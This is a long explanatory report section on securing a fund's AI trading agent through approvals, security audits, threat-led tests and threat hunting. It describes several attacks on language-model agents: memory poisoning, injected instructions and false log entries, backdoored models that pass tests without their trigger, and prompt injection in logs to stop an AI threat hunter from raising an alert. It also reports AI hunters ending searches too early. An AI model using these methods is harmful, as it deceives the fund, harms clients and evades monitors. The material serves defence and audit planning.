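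Reviewers can approve requests out of habit even when they have plenty of time. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the first malicious request arrives after 250 working days, by which time the reviewer has approved almost 10,000 honest ones. Checking each request for five minutes would take more than three hours a day. Checking each for ten seconds would take less than seven minutes a day, but such a brief check gives very little protection.

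Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails that identified an error, but staff didn't act on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't review them when they arrived, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

The fund can keep approvals meaningful by asking for fewer of them. It might require them only for large payments, new recipients and exceptions to the order cap, which could mean a few requests a week. Wang and Saxena similarly recommend a second approval for large or urgent orders. The fund could also send reviewers an occasional fake request to see whether they catch it.

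People are generally more useful for restarting an agent than for stopping it in a crisis. Software can freeze orders within a second, but someone has to investigate whether the cause was an attack. Staff still need a way to withdraw the agent's authority at any time, in case they notice something the software missed. They can also start lifting halts out of habit. In the simulation, a supervisor who had to lift every false halt for the Gemini agents would do so about 16 times in a normal trading day, and might well lift a real halt just as quickly.

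## What security audits can establish

A hard limit protects the fund only if someone installed it and set it correctly, and no one has changed it since. A security audit is a planned examination of whether stated protections exist and work. It should find mistakes such as an order cap that someone raised to $20 million for one trade and forgot to lower.

People use the word "audit" for at least five different examinations, and the fund could pass one and fail another.

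| Examination | Question it answers | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Has the fund adopted the policies and controls that a rule or standard requires? | That the controls work or that staff follow the policies |
| Code and configuration review | Does this version of the software contain the control, and how has the fund set it? | That the fund runs the same version, or still will next month |
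| Validation of the model's decisions | Does the model decide well on the cases tested? | How it responds to inputs that an attacker has chosen |
| Penetration test | Can a hired tester break into a particular system? | That nobody can reach the system through an employee or another system |
| Threat-led penetration test | Can testers who imitate a known adversary reach a chosen goal on live systems? | That a different adversary, or the same one with more time, would fail |

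Whether an audit finds a forgotten order cap depends on what the auditor examines. If a fund's policy limits orders to $5 million but its settings still allow $20 million, a compliance reviewer reads the policy and passes the fund. A code reviewer opens the settings and finds the $20 million cap. A penetration tester sends a $6 million order, and the order tool accepts it. Someone validating the model may never look at the cap, because it is outside the model.

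The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides model validation into three parts: checking that the design makes sense, comparing the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitoring the model for deterioration. This works well for ordinary errors. If the agent handles 990 of 1,000 genuine news reports sensibly, the fund has learned a lot about the agent's error rate but much less about its security, because an attacker will look for reports like the other ten and send only those. According to the guidance, material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. In the extreme case, a model with a backdoor can pass every test that lacks the trigger.

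### Fifteen designs on paper, seven in code

In their study of trading schemes, Wang and Saxena did something close to an audit of published trading agents. From 127 papers, they selected 15 designs that make trading decisions and are described in enough detail to assess. They used a checklist of evidence to give each design full, partial or no credit on nine criteria. Four concern market stress: noticing a crash early, reacting without waiting for the model, containing losses and recovering afterwards. The other five concern attacks through manipulated news sources, injected instructions, misused tools, corrupted memory, and captured agents that attack others.

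No design earned full credit on any stress criterion, and 39 of the 60 stress ratings were "no credit". On the attack criteria, 9 of 75 ratings were full credit. In each case, the designers had left out the vulnerable part, for example by giving the agent no long-term memory. No paper described a way to halt trading without calling the model, and none described both recording where news came from and requiring a second source.

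"No credit" means that the paper doesn't describe a control, though a working system might still have it. Wang and Saxena therefore applied the same criteria to the seven designs with released code. The ratings from paper and code agreed in 39 of 63 cases (62%). The code scored better in 21 cases and worse in 3.

Ten of the 21 improvements, those concerning tools and captured agents, arise because none of the releases contains software that places orders, so an attacker has nothing to misuse. That advantage disappears when a fund connects the agent to its broker. All three of the worse ratings belong to QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss that the released code lacks. Two other protections, FinMem's cautious mode and ContestTrade's contest that ranks its agents, are in the released code but never run. The reviewers still gave partial credit for them.

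The code also contains flaws that a paper would be unlikely to mention. When a download fails, one of FinRobot's tools passes the model an error message that includes a secret access token. FinMem and FinAgent store memories in a file format that can run hidden code when the agent loads the file, so someone who can alter a memory file may be able to take over the computer. TradingAgents keeps a log of past decisions in which text written by the model can imitate the start of a new entry, so an attacker who injects text could add a decision that the agent never made.

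Documents are weak evidence because they record what the designers intended at the time. The designers may have left the work unfinished, changed it later, or missed the flaw. Documents also go out of date. Twelve of the 15 papers report using models from the GPT-4 family, while the current TradingAgents release uses GPT-6 Sol by default. The fund's own security policy has the same weaknesses, and so will a compliance review that relies on it.

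In Wang and Saxena's code review, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examined each release three times and cited the lines that supported its judgments. The three runs agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings, and a separate reading of the cited lines settled the rest. But the model had seen the ratings from the papers, which may have biased it towards agreeing with them, so the true rate of agreement could be below 62%. In another comparison, an AI model's assessment differed from the human experts' on 53% of individual judgments. The fund can use a model to search its code for problems, but a person should check what it finds and a sample of the code where it finds nothing.

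### A threat-led test, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) distinguishes threat-led tests from conventional penetration tests in its recitals. A conventional test often examines a single system in isolation, while a threat-led test imitates a targeted attack on the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. The regulation supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology risk in finance, and follows the method for threat-led tests in the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

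The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, also runs a more flexible scheme called Advanced Red Teaming (ART), in which an institution chooses the parts that suit its size and budget. Its *ART Threat Intelligence Guide* (2026) explains how to prepare the simulated attack.

Five groups take part in a test under the European rules. A small control team inside the firm manages the test, outside intelligence specialists research the threats, and the red team carries out the attack. The blue team, the staff who normally defend the firm, doesn't know that a test is under way. Officials from the supervising authority follow every stage.

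1. **Scope.** The firm chooses which critical functions to test and sets "flags", the targets that the red team will try to reach. The firm has six months from the authority's notice to submit this plan, which its board and the authority must approve.
2. **Intelligence.** The intelligence specialists study who might attack the firm and what those attackers could find out about it. In ART they may use only passive methods, such as reading websites and leaked data, because scanning the firm's systems could alert the blue team. The most thorough ART version takes at least six weeks. It starts with ten or more possible attackers and narrows them to about five. The basic version takes two to four weeks and covers about three.
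3. **Scenarios.** The control team's leader picks at least three scenarios, which differ in attacker and method. At most one may involve a speculative future threat. Each describes how the attackers get in, move through the firm's systems and get out.
4. **Covert attack.** The red team attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks and reports to the control team weekly. If it gets stuck, the control team can offer a "leg-up", such as a login, so that the later steps still get a test.
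5. **Joint review.** Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the red and blue teams replay it together. They also explore attacks that the red team had no time to try, an exercise known as purple teaming. The ECB made this exercise mandatory under TIBER-EU in 2025.
6. **Repair.** The firm submits a plan that gives the root cause of each weakness, the proposed fix, the people responsible, and the risk of leaving it alone. It has eight weeks to do so after the authority accepts the two teams' reports.

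If the firm uses all the time allowed, takes four weeks for intelligence and runs the attack for the minimum 12 weeks, the process takes 60 weeks from notice to repair plan (26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8). Waiting for the authority's approvals adds more time, and the repairs come after the plan.

De Nederlandsche Bank generally treats an intelligence report as valid for 24 months, reasoning that neither an institution's systems nor the threats to it change much in that time. That may be reasonable for a bank's payment system, but it is doubtful for the fund, because both trading agents and AI-assisted attacks became markedly more common within a few months of 2026. The fund should update its scenarios more often than every 24 months.

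### One scenario for the fund

The fund's first scenario could imitate the October 2026 theft from Binance, in which the attackers used a fake job interview to infect an engineer's computer. The flag is a payment to the wrong bank account. To protect real clients, the control team invents an investor with $1,000 in the fund and opens a second account to receive the diverted money.

- **In.** The red team poses as a recruiter and tries to persuade an engineer to run a harmless program on a work laptop. If nobody has done so after three weeks, the control team supplies a laptop and its login as a leg-up.
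- **Through.** From that laptop, the red team tries to reach the agent's memory and replace the invented investor's bank details. The investor then asks to withdraw the $1,000. The red team captures the flag if the signing service pays the second account.
- **Out.** The red team tries to leave with a copy of the agent's instructions before anyone notices. It then tells the control team everything it changed, and removes its software.

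The fund can learn from a partial result. If the red team changed the memory but the signing service blocked a payment to an unverified account, the hard limit worked but the memory protection failed. If the payment went out even though an engineer had reported the recruiter on the first day, the fund needs to find out why nobody acted on the report. If the red team was given a login as a leg-up, the test does not show how hard it is to get one.

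A second scenario, the false report of a cancelled contract, is harder to test realistically. The red team can't publish a lie about a real manufacturer, because other investors might trade on it. The control team would have to insert the story into the fund's news feed and intercept the agent's order before it reached the market. The test would show how the agent reacts, but not whether an outsider could get the story into the feed or whether the broker's limits would stop the order. Criminals don't work under these restrictions, so such a test can understate the danger.

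### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 26 of DORA requires certain financial firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, although the authority can change the frequency (Springlex, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022). DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, and the Commission's detailed rules since July of that year. *Threat-Led Penetration Testing, explained*, from the explanatory site DORA TLPT, gives 17 January 2028 as the deadline for the first round.

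The duty falls on systemically important banks, the largest trading venues and insurers, and firms that process very large volumes of payments, unless the authority exempts them. Fund managers have to test only if an authority decides their importance and technology risks justify it. A $500 million fund would probably not have to. Firms under DORA must also do more ordinary testing. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, says in *DORA* that firms should test critical systems at least once a year, and again after larger changes, incidents or upgrades.

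The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to make high-risk AI systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes protections against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The fund faces many of these threats, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. The part of Annex III quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists only two financial uses as high-risk, judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. It expressly excludes fraud detection and does not mention trading, so Article 15's requirements don't apply to the fund's agent or a bank's fraud model.

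These duties have not started, even for credit-scoring systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, sets their start date as 2 December 2027. A system that a private company puts into use before then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. A footnote in the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but asks banks to work out suitable controls themselves. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators have said they will ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's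 *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

None of these rules would require an American fund of this size to test whether false news can fool its agent. The fund's broker has to certify its own trading controls every year, but that certificate doesn't cover the fund's agent. If the fund wants its agent audited, it must decide for itself what to examine and how often.

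### How long a fault survives

Suppose audits take place every *T* days, and each has a probability *d* of finding a particular fault. If the fault appears at a random moment, the next audit is *T*/2 days away on average. Each audit that misses it adds another *T* days, and the average number of misses before a success is (1 − *d*)/*d*. The mean exposure is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *d*)/*d*

With *d* = 0.7, yearly audits leave a fault in place for about 339 days on average, and quarterly audits for about 85.

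The insider imagined earlier, who sends a false supplier three $90,000 payments a week, takes about $13 million in 339 days and $3.3 million in 85. The frequency of audits can also matter more than their thoroughness. Quarterly audits that each find only 40% of faults leave an average exposure of 182.5 days, the same as a yearly audit that finds every fault.

The formula assumes that nobody finds the fault between audits, that the fund repairs it as soon as an audit finds it, and that faults appear at times unrelated to the audit schedule. An insider who knows the schedule can break the last assumption by introducing a fault the day after an audit. The next audit is then *T* days away, and the mean exposure rises to *T*/*d*, which is 521 days for yearly audits and 130 for quarterly ones. The fund can avoid this by keeping some of the audit dates secret.

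The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault, which is the assumption most likely to be false. An audit could find 70% of faults because it has a 70% chance of finding each one. Four audits would then leave less than 1% of faults undiscovered (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%). Or it could find 70% because its method always reveals some kinds of fault and never reveals others, in which case 30% remain undiscovered however many times the audit is repeated. Most auditors are probably somewhere in between, so changing the method or the auditor will often find more faults than repeating the same checklist sooner.

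### When the model changes after the audit

An audit describes the system as it was on the day of the audit. The fund in the example runs its own copy of the model, so it can check whether the weights file has changed by comparing it with a recorded fingerprint. A fund that rents its model cannot do this, and the supplier may replace the model under the same name or adjust the hidden instructions around it without telling the fund. DORA's requirement to test again after larger upgrades doesn't help a fund that is unaware of the upgrade. If the supplier changed the model every 60 days, a yearly validation would describe the model in use for at most 60 days out of 365.

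The fund should ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and a contract that requires notice before any change. It can also save 200 past decisions, including several forged reports, and run them through the model every night. A sudden rise in the number of changed answers suggests that the model has changed. This test costs little, but it covers only those 200 cases, and a model that still rejects the old forgeries may accept a new one. The Federal Reserve notes that suppliers may withhold the code, data and methods that a bank would have if it had built the model itself. The bank can then test what the model does but is less likely to find out why.

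### Who does the audit, and what they can see

In a fund with thirty employees, the person best able to audit the order tool may be the one who wrote it. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get them fixed. An outside firm may have the expertise but lack the independence if the manager who hires it wants a clean report. Having the firm report to the fund's board would reduce that pressure.

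European rules require a firm that uses its own staff as testers to hire outside testers for every third test, and the threat intelligence must always come from outside the firm. De Nederlandsche Bank lets a single company supply both the intelligence and the testers for an Advanced Red Teaming (ART) test, if it keeps the two groups separate. The bank warns that such a company may write scenarios to suit its own testers' skills.

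A narrow scope can make an honest audit misleading, for example if the fund asks for a test of "the AI system" and the testers examine only the model. The Commission's rules address this by letting the authority veto the scope. In ART, the intelligence specialists report a serious weakness at a supplier even if the institution has excluded suppliers from the test. A fund without a supervising authority could also let its auditors report serious weaknesses outside the agreed scope. When it tells investors that it passed an audit, it should state which systems the auditors examined, when, and with what access.

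Auditors also become a target. They may need passwords, source code, the agent's instructions and perhaps the weights, and their report lists the fund's weaknesses, which would save a thief weeks of research. The European rules require testers to remove their backdoors and malware, securely delete any passwords they obtained, and build in switches that stop their tools outside the agreed dates and systems. Testers must also carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The fund can add other precautions, such as temporary logins and a rule that auditors examine the weights only on the fund's computers.

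A covert test can also lead the fund to call off its defenders during a real attack. When the blue team notices an intruder, the control team may step in to keep the response from escalating and exposing the test, but the intruder could be a real criminal who broke in during the same 12 weeks. Before stepping in, the control team should check the suspicious activity against the red team's log and treat anything the red team can't account for as an attack.

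## Threat hunting for intruders already inside

A security audit can show that the fund's protections worked on the day of the audit, but an intruder may have got past them a month earlier. Threat hunting is the search for intruders who got in without raising an alarm. Hunters assume a break-in has happened and look for traces of it. Their main aim is to shorten dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and their discovery.

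*TaHiTI* (van Os, Bakker and colleagues, 2018), short for Targeted Hunting integrating Threat Intelligence, is one of the fullest public guides to threat hunting. Staff from several Dutch financial institutions wrote it and released it for anyone to use. The guide distinguishes hunting from other security work that people often confuse with it.

| Activity | What starts it | Example at the fund |
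|---|---|---|
| Alarm monitoring | An alert from security software | An analyst checks why one account logged in from two countries within an hour |
| Threat intelligence | New information about attackers | An analyst reads how hackers robbed Binance and judges whether they might target the fund |
| Penetration testing | An agreement to attack a system | A hired tester tries to change the agent's memory |
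| Threat hunting | A suspicion that someone got in unnoticed | A hunter searches last month's records for changes to the memory that the agent didn't make |

Van Os and colleagues also don't count anything a tool can do by itself as hunting. They would exclude software that compares every file with a list of known malicious files, however useful it is.

Milani, Anderson and Storey (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive-Support Tool for Threat Hunters*, found definitions of threat hunting ranging from any manual or machine-assisted search to work that must be proactive and repeated in cycles. According to an industry report they cite, the field still has no formally accepted method. The fund needs to ask what a supplier means by the term, because it could be buying a skilled investigator or a program that runs the same searches every night.

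### From a suspicion to a hypothesis

The Dutch method has three phases.

1. **Initiate.** Something prompts a hunt, such as a report of a new kind of attack, an earlier incident or the result of an authorised test attack. The hunters write a short description with a first hypothesis and a priority, and add it to a list of possible hunts.
2. **Hunt.** They pick one from the list, sharpen the hypothesis, and decide which records and methods of analysis they need. Then they search. If records are missing or the hypothesis proves too vague, they revise the plan and search again.
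3. **Finalise.** They write down what they found and pass it to the people who can use it. A break-in goes to the incident response team, and a gap in the alarms goes to whoever runs the monitoring.

Van Os and colleagues consider searching data for anything odd much less likely to produce valuable results than testing a hypothesis. They want the hypothesis to be precise, fit what is known about attackers, and be testable in a reasonable time. "Attackers are stealing data" is too broad because it gives no clear place to start. Their better version is that attackers are hiding stolen data in DNS traffic, the lookups that computers make to turn website names into addresses. Hunters can test this by checking for computers that, in total, send far more data in their lookups than they receive.

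Threat hunters cannot disprove some hypotheses. For example, if they suspect that attackers are removing all evidence of their presence, they would expect to find no evidence whether or not the suspicion is true. They can look for specific signs, such as a cleared log, but not finding any does not rule out an intruder.

#### The pyramid of pain

The security researcher David Bianco's "pyramid of pain" ranks the traces of an attack by how hard they are for attackers to change. File fingerprints are at the bottom because altering one character of a file changes its fingerprint completely. The levels above are, in order, internet addresses, domain names, the marks that an attacker's software leaves on computers and networks, and the software itself. The attacker's methods are at the top.

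After the Binance theft, for example, the fund could block the fingerprint of the malicious file and the address of the attackers' server. The attackers could replace both in an afternoon, but they would find it much harder to change their method of installing software with an engineer's stolen credentials. A hunter who looks for software installed under an engineer's name while that engineer was asleep could find them whatever file they used.

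An intruder's methods are also the hardest traces to find, because they resemble normal work. Engineers install software every day, and some work at night. The lower layers may be getting even easier for intruders to change. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, describes malware that tries to evade detection by querying language models while it runs.

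### A hunt through the agent's memory

The Dutch guide predates trading agents built on language models, but its method suits them. Suppose that over two weeks in November the fund's agent buys shares in a small mining company 14 times, for about $300,000 each time. No purchase breaks a limit or sets off an alarm. A risk manager finds the purchases odd because the agent has never bought shares in such a small company. Each time, the agent's logged reasoning refers to its own earlier research on the company, but nobody at the fund has seen that research.

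Memory poisoning would explain this, but so would honest but bad research. To tell the two apart, the hunters test the hypothesis that someone altered the agent's memory after 1 September without going through the agent, and that the agent relied on the alteration when it bought the shares.

They need six kinds of record.

| Record | What the hunters learn from it |
|---|---|
| Daily backups of the memory | Which entries appeared, changed or vanished, and on which day |
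| The memory database's log of changes | Which account made each change, and when |
| The log of what the model produced | What the agent itself decided to store |
| Logins and software installations | Who was using each account, and from which computer |
| The log of what the model read | Whether an altered entry reached the model before a purchase |
| The broker's trade records | Whether the trades described in the memory happened |

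The hunters' main check is to compare the memory with the log of the model's outputs. Suppose the memory holds 9,000 entries, and the hunters find a matching output for 8,940 of them. A maintenance program accounts for another 52, and the hunters confirm from the installation records that an engineer was authorised to run it. The remaining eight entries, which all praise the mining company, are unexplained.

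An altered entry may have had no effect, so the hunters check whether the agent read any of the eight before each purchase. Because the fund runs its own copy of the model, they can also rerun the decisions using the original news and prices, with and without the eight entries. A model's answers can vary, so each version needs several runs. If the agent buys in 18 of 20 runs with the entries and in 1 of 20 without them, the entries almost certainly caused the purchases.

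The change log might show that an engineer's account wrote the eight entries at 3 a.m. while the engineer was on a flight. Together with the repeated decisions, that would confirm the hypothesis. The response team would then take over, while the hunters look for other systems the same intruder reached. The response team should copy the altered memory before restoring a clean one, because restoring it overwrites the evidence.

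To reject the hypothesis, the hunters would need to match every memory entry to an output or an authorised change. They would also need complete logs for the period, stored where someone with access to the memory could not edit them. Van Os and colleagues warn that rejecting a hypothesis is difficult and risky, because hunters must thoroughly convince themselves that something isn't there.

The hunt could be inconclusive if the change log goes back only 30 days, or if an intruder edited the model's output log to match the false entries, or added an entry in the morning and deleted it before the nightly backup. *TaHiTI*, a shorter version of the guide from the Dutch payments association Betaalvereniging, calls a hunt failed if the necessary data doesn't exist, but the fund would still have learned which log to start keeping.

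Even a convincing refutation rules out only the route of attack described in the hypothesis. In the ElizaOS attack, the agent itself stored the attacker's message, so the false memory would match the agent's own output and pass this comparison. To catch that, the hunters need a second hypothesis, tested by comparing what the memory describes with independent records such as the broker's.

Once the hunters have worked out the first comparison, the fund can run it automatically every night, and the hunters can move on to something else. Under the strict Dutch definition, the automated comparison counts as monitoring rather than hunting.

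Hunting may be too ambitious for a fund with thirty employees. Van Os and colleagues say an organisation that struggles with ordinary monitoring may not be ready for it. The fund could hire outside hunters for a few weeks a year, but they can't search logs the fund never kept. The fund should also involve its lawyers before a hunt starts, since hunting can expose a lot about what employees do on their computers.

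### When there is no intruder to find

The same hunt would find nothing after Tuesday's false report of a cancelled contract. The report cost the fund up to $240,000, but whoever posted it never entered the fund's systems.

Staff can check the fund's log of the news its agent read for reports that the publisher later withdrew or the company denied. This can establish that a report was false, but an honest mistake looks much the same in the log. To find out whether someone planted the report for profit, an investigator would want to know who sold the shares short just before it appeared. Brokers and exchanges hold those records, which a regulator can demand but the fund can't. A fund that suspects a planted story will therefore usually learn more by reporting it to the regulator than by continuing to search its own servers.

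### Nine real alerts and a thousand false ones

Intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the fund's systems record 1,000,000 sessions in a year, a session being one period in which a person or program is logged in. Ten of them are malicious. A test catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It produces

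10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

The test's recall, the share of real attacks it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. A vendor could truthfully call this test 99.9% accurate. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the fund needs 168 hours to find nine malicious sessions, which is more than four weeks of work for one person.

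In general, if a share *p* of sessions is malicious, the recall is *r*, and the test wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent sessions,

precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When only a tiny share of sessions belong to intruders, the test must flag only a tiny share of innocent sessions. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could flag only one innocent session in about 111,000, instead of one in 1,000.

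The fund can also raise *p* by using a good hypothesis to test fewer sessions. Suppose only 2,000 sessions changed the agent's memory, and all ten malicious ones are among them. The same test on those sessions gives nine true alerts and two false ones, a precision of 82%. But if only four of the ten malicious sessions changed the memory, the hunters will miss the other six because they never test them.

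The invented numbers are plausible. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one real security centre in which only 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. An analyst there would check 10,000 alerts, on average, to find one from a true attack.

### Two tests of AI hunters

A language model can read records far faster than a person, so it might make wide searches practical. Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on how well this works.

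#### Raw logs and no starting point

Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records that included recordings of real attack techniques. Without hints, the models had to query the database, work out which events were malicious, and submit the exact time of each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average, and no run by any model found them all.

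To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords or collecting files. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did not reach it in any.

An April 2026 update tested 11 models, with 50 queries per hunt. They included the newer Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*. Opus 4.6 still came first, with 4.49%, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. GPT-5 found 2.24%. Opus 4.6 cost about $18 per run and GPT-5 about $1. No model passed, and some stopped before using all their queries because they had assessed the hunt as complete.

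Security Today (2026) reports a much higher figure for the same model, an average of 46% of the evidence in each category, ranging from 63% in the best category to 25% for data collection. The gap is probably so large because this figure averages across categories, while the 4.49% counts every event. A single noisy action can create thousands of events, and a model that misses most of them may still do well in the quieter categories. For the fund, 4.49% slightly understates the model's usefulness, since finding one event can be enough to start an investigation. The early stopping is more worrying, because an intruder benefits if the hunter ends the search too soon.

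#### Starting from an existing incident

Microsoft has put an AI investigator into use at tens of thousands of organisations. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, describe how it works:

1. It picks up an incident that other software has already assembled from related alerts and marked as important.
2. It gathers records about the people, computers and addresses involved, and arranges them in a timeline. It does this twice, the second time following new names that turned up in the first round.
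3. A language model proposes explanations, including innocent ones, and looks for evidence for and against each.
4. If it finds malicious activity that the original alerts missed, it issues a new alert. Ordinary software blocks alerts that lack supporting records.

Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 871 (80.1%) correct. The system issued new alerts for about 15% of the incidents it investigated. A typical investigation took 28 minutes and cost about $2 in language model usage.

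The customers' grades don't measure what the system missed, so Freitas and Gharib tested that separately. They took ten complex incidents, hid the alerts from one stage of each attack, and checked whether the system could recover the hidden activity. With a newer model, GPT-5.4, its recall was 66% and its precision 97%. Ten incidents is a small sample, and about ten other alerts remained visible in each, so the system always had strong evidence that something was wrong. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that this test can't cover every attack, particularly those that leave no observable records. A false public post would leave almost no such records.

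#### Why both results can be right

The 3.8% measures recall and the 80.1% measures precision, and one program could achieve both. Suppose an intrusion leaves 1,000 malicious events and a program flags 50 events, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 4%.

The tasks differed as well. Microsoft's system starts where other software has already found something suspicious, which raises the share of malicious activity among the records it reads, just as testing only 2,000 sessions did. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, the model had to find that starting point itself. Microsoft's system also surrounds the model with elaborate software that selects records and organises the search. When Freitas and Gharib replaced the investigation stage with a model that judged each record separately, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.26.

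Wang and colleagues, at a Chinese research laboratory, tested a task that lies between these two. Each model received three leads, one from a real part of the attack and two from innocent activity, and had to reconstruct what the attacker did. With full logs, looking up the leads alone gave enough evidence to establish 16.4% of the attacker's actions that the logs could prove. After investigating further, MiniMax-M3 had enough evidence for 59.0% of them, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in the benchmark's April results, had enough for 80.3%. The leads helped, but the models found most of the evidence by investigating beyond them.

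The 11 models averaged only 44.3% across seven sets of logs of varying completeness. Their written reports cited enough evidence for just 25.0%, so they often left out proof they had found. The logs came from simulated attacks on ten occasions, and every case contained an attack. The test therefore doesn't show how often a model would report an intruder in a network that had none.

Both of the earlier results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Simbian, which runs the Cyber Defense Benchmark, sells AI agents for threat hunting, and its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, co-wrote the paper with two others. The finding that models fail without extra software suits Simbian because it supplies such software. Microsoft's researchers evaluated Microsoft's own product, using grades from the few customers who chose to give them. The results may still be accurate, but the fund should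 test any such product on its own records before relying on it.

#### Intruders can write to the hunter

An AI hunter reads text that intruders can influence, such as file names, commands and email subjects. An intruder could put a prompt injection in this text, telling the model that the activity is a routine test. Freitas and Gharib limit this risk by accepting only answers in a fixed format and tying each alert to real records. These checks should stop the model from issuing an alert based on invented evidence. They do less against an intruder who wants to prevent an alert, because a suppressed alert looks the same as a search that found nothing. The fund can reduce this danger by letting the hunter read logs but not change anything, and by having people review a sample of the cases it closes.

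### How long intruders stay

In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got jobs under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, software for keeping secret access, lasted 393 days on average.

These figures cover only intruders who were eventually found, in cases serious enough to involve a specialist firm. Better hunting can therefore make the statistics look worse for a while, because discovering an intruder after 400 days adds a very long case that would otherwise be missing from the data.

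Victims also often learn of a break-in from someone else. They found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases and the attackers in the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom. A thief quietly misusing the fund's agent has no reason to tell the fund about the break-in.

Long intrusions are hard to trace because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for 393 days, those logs cover less than a quarter of the stay and don't show how it began. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises keeping logs for much longer. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect in their simulated attacks. With full logs, they could prove 97.3% of the attacker's actions, but only 65.3% remained provable when they applied different time limits to different kinds of log. The agent's memory changes and outputs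 are mostly text and cost little to store, so the fund could keep several years of them.

#### Does hunting shorten the stay?

Threat hunting probably works when hunters are good and the logs are complete, but there is little direct evidence. Betaalvereniging cites a survey in which organisations that hunt reported that they respond to incidents better. People who have paid for hunting may be inclined to think it worked, and organisations that hunt probably have better security in other ways too. Mandiant recommends routine hunting but doesn't compare organisations that hunt with similar ones that don't. Its own figures show no simple connection between self-detection and dwell time, since victims detected more break-ins themselves in 2025 and the median dwell time still rose. The rise may be due to a larger number of espionage cases.

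Suppose the fund hunts once a month, and each hunt has an independent 50% chance of finding an intruder who is present. By the formula used for audits, the intruder would stay 45 days on average if nothing else revealed them, which compares well with 122 days. Monthly hunts would help much less against attackers like those at Binance, who waited nine days after reaching the wallet engineers' computers and then emptied the first wallets of XRP in four minutes. A monthly hunt on a random date has a 30% chance of falling within those nine days, and so a 15% chance of finding the intruder in time. Weekly hunts would raise that to at least 50%, but would take four times the work unless software did most of the searching.

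The fund could measure the effect itself. A tester could plant harmless false entries on random dates in copies of the agent's memory that no live trade depends on. The hunters would search half of the copies, chosen at random, and leave the other half to the ordinary alarms. After a few dozen entries, the fund could compare how long they went undetected in each half. The tester would have to vary how the entries got there, or the hunters would soon learn to find only the tester's entries.
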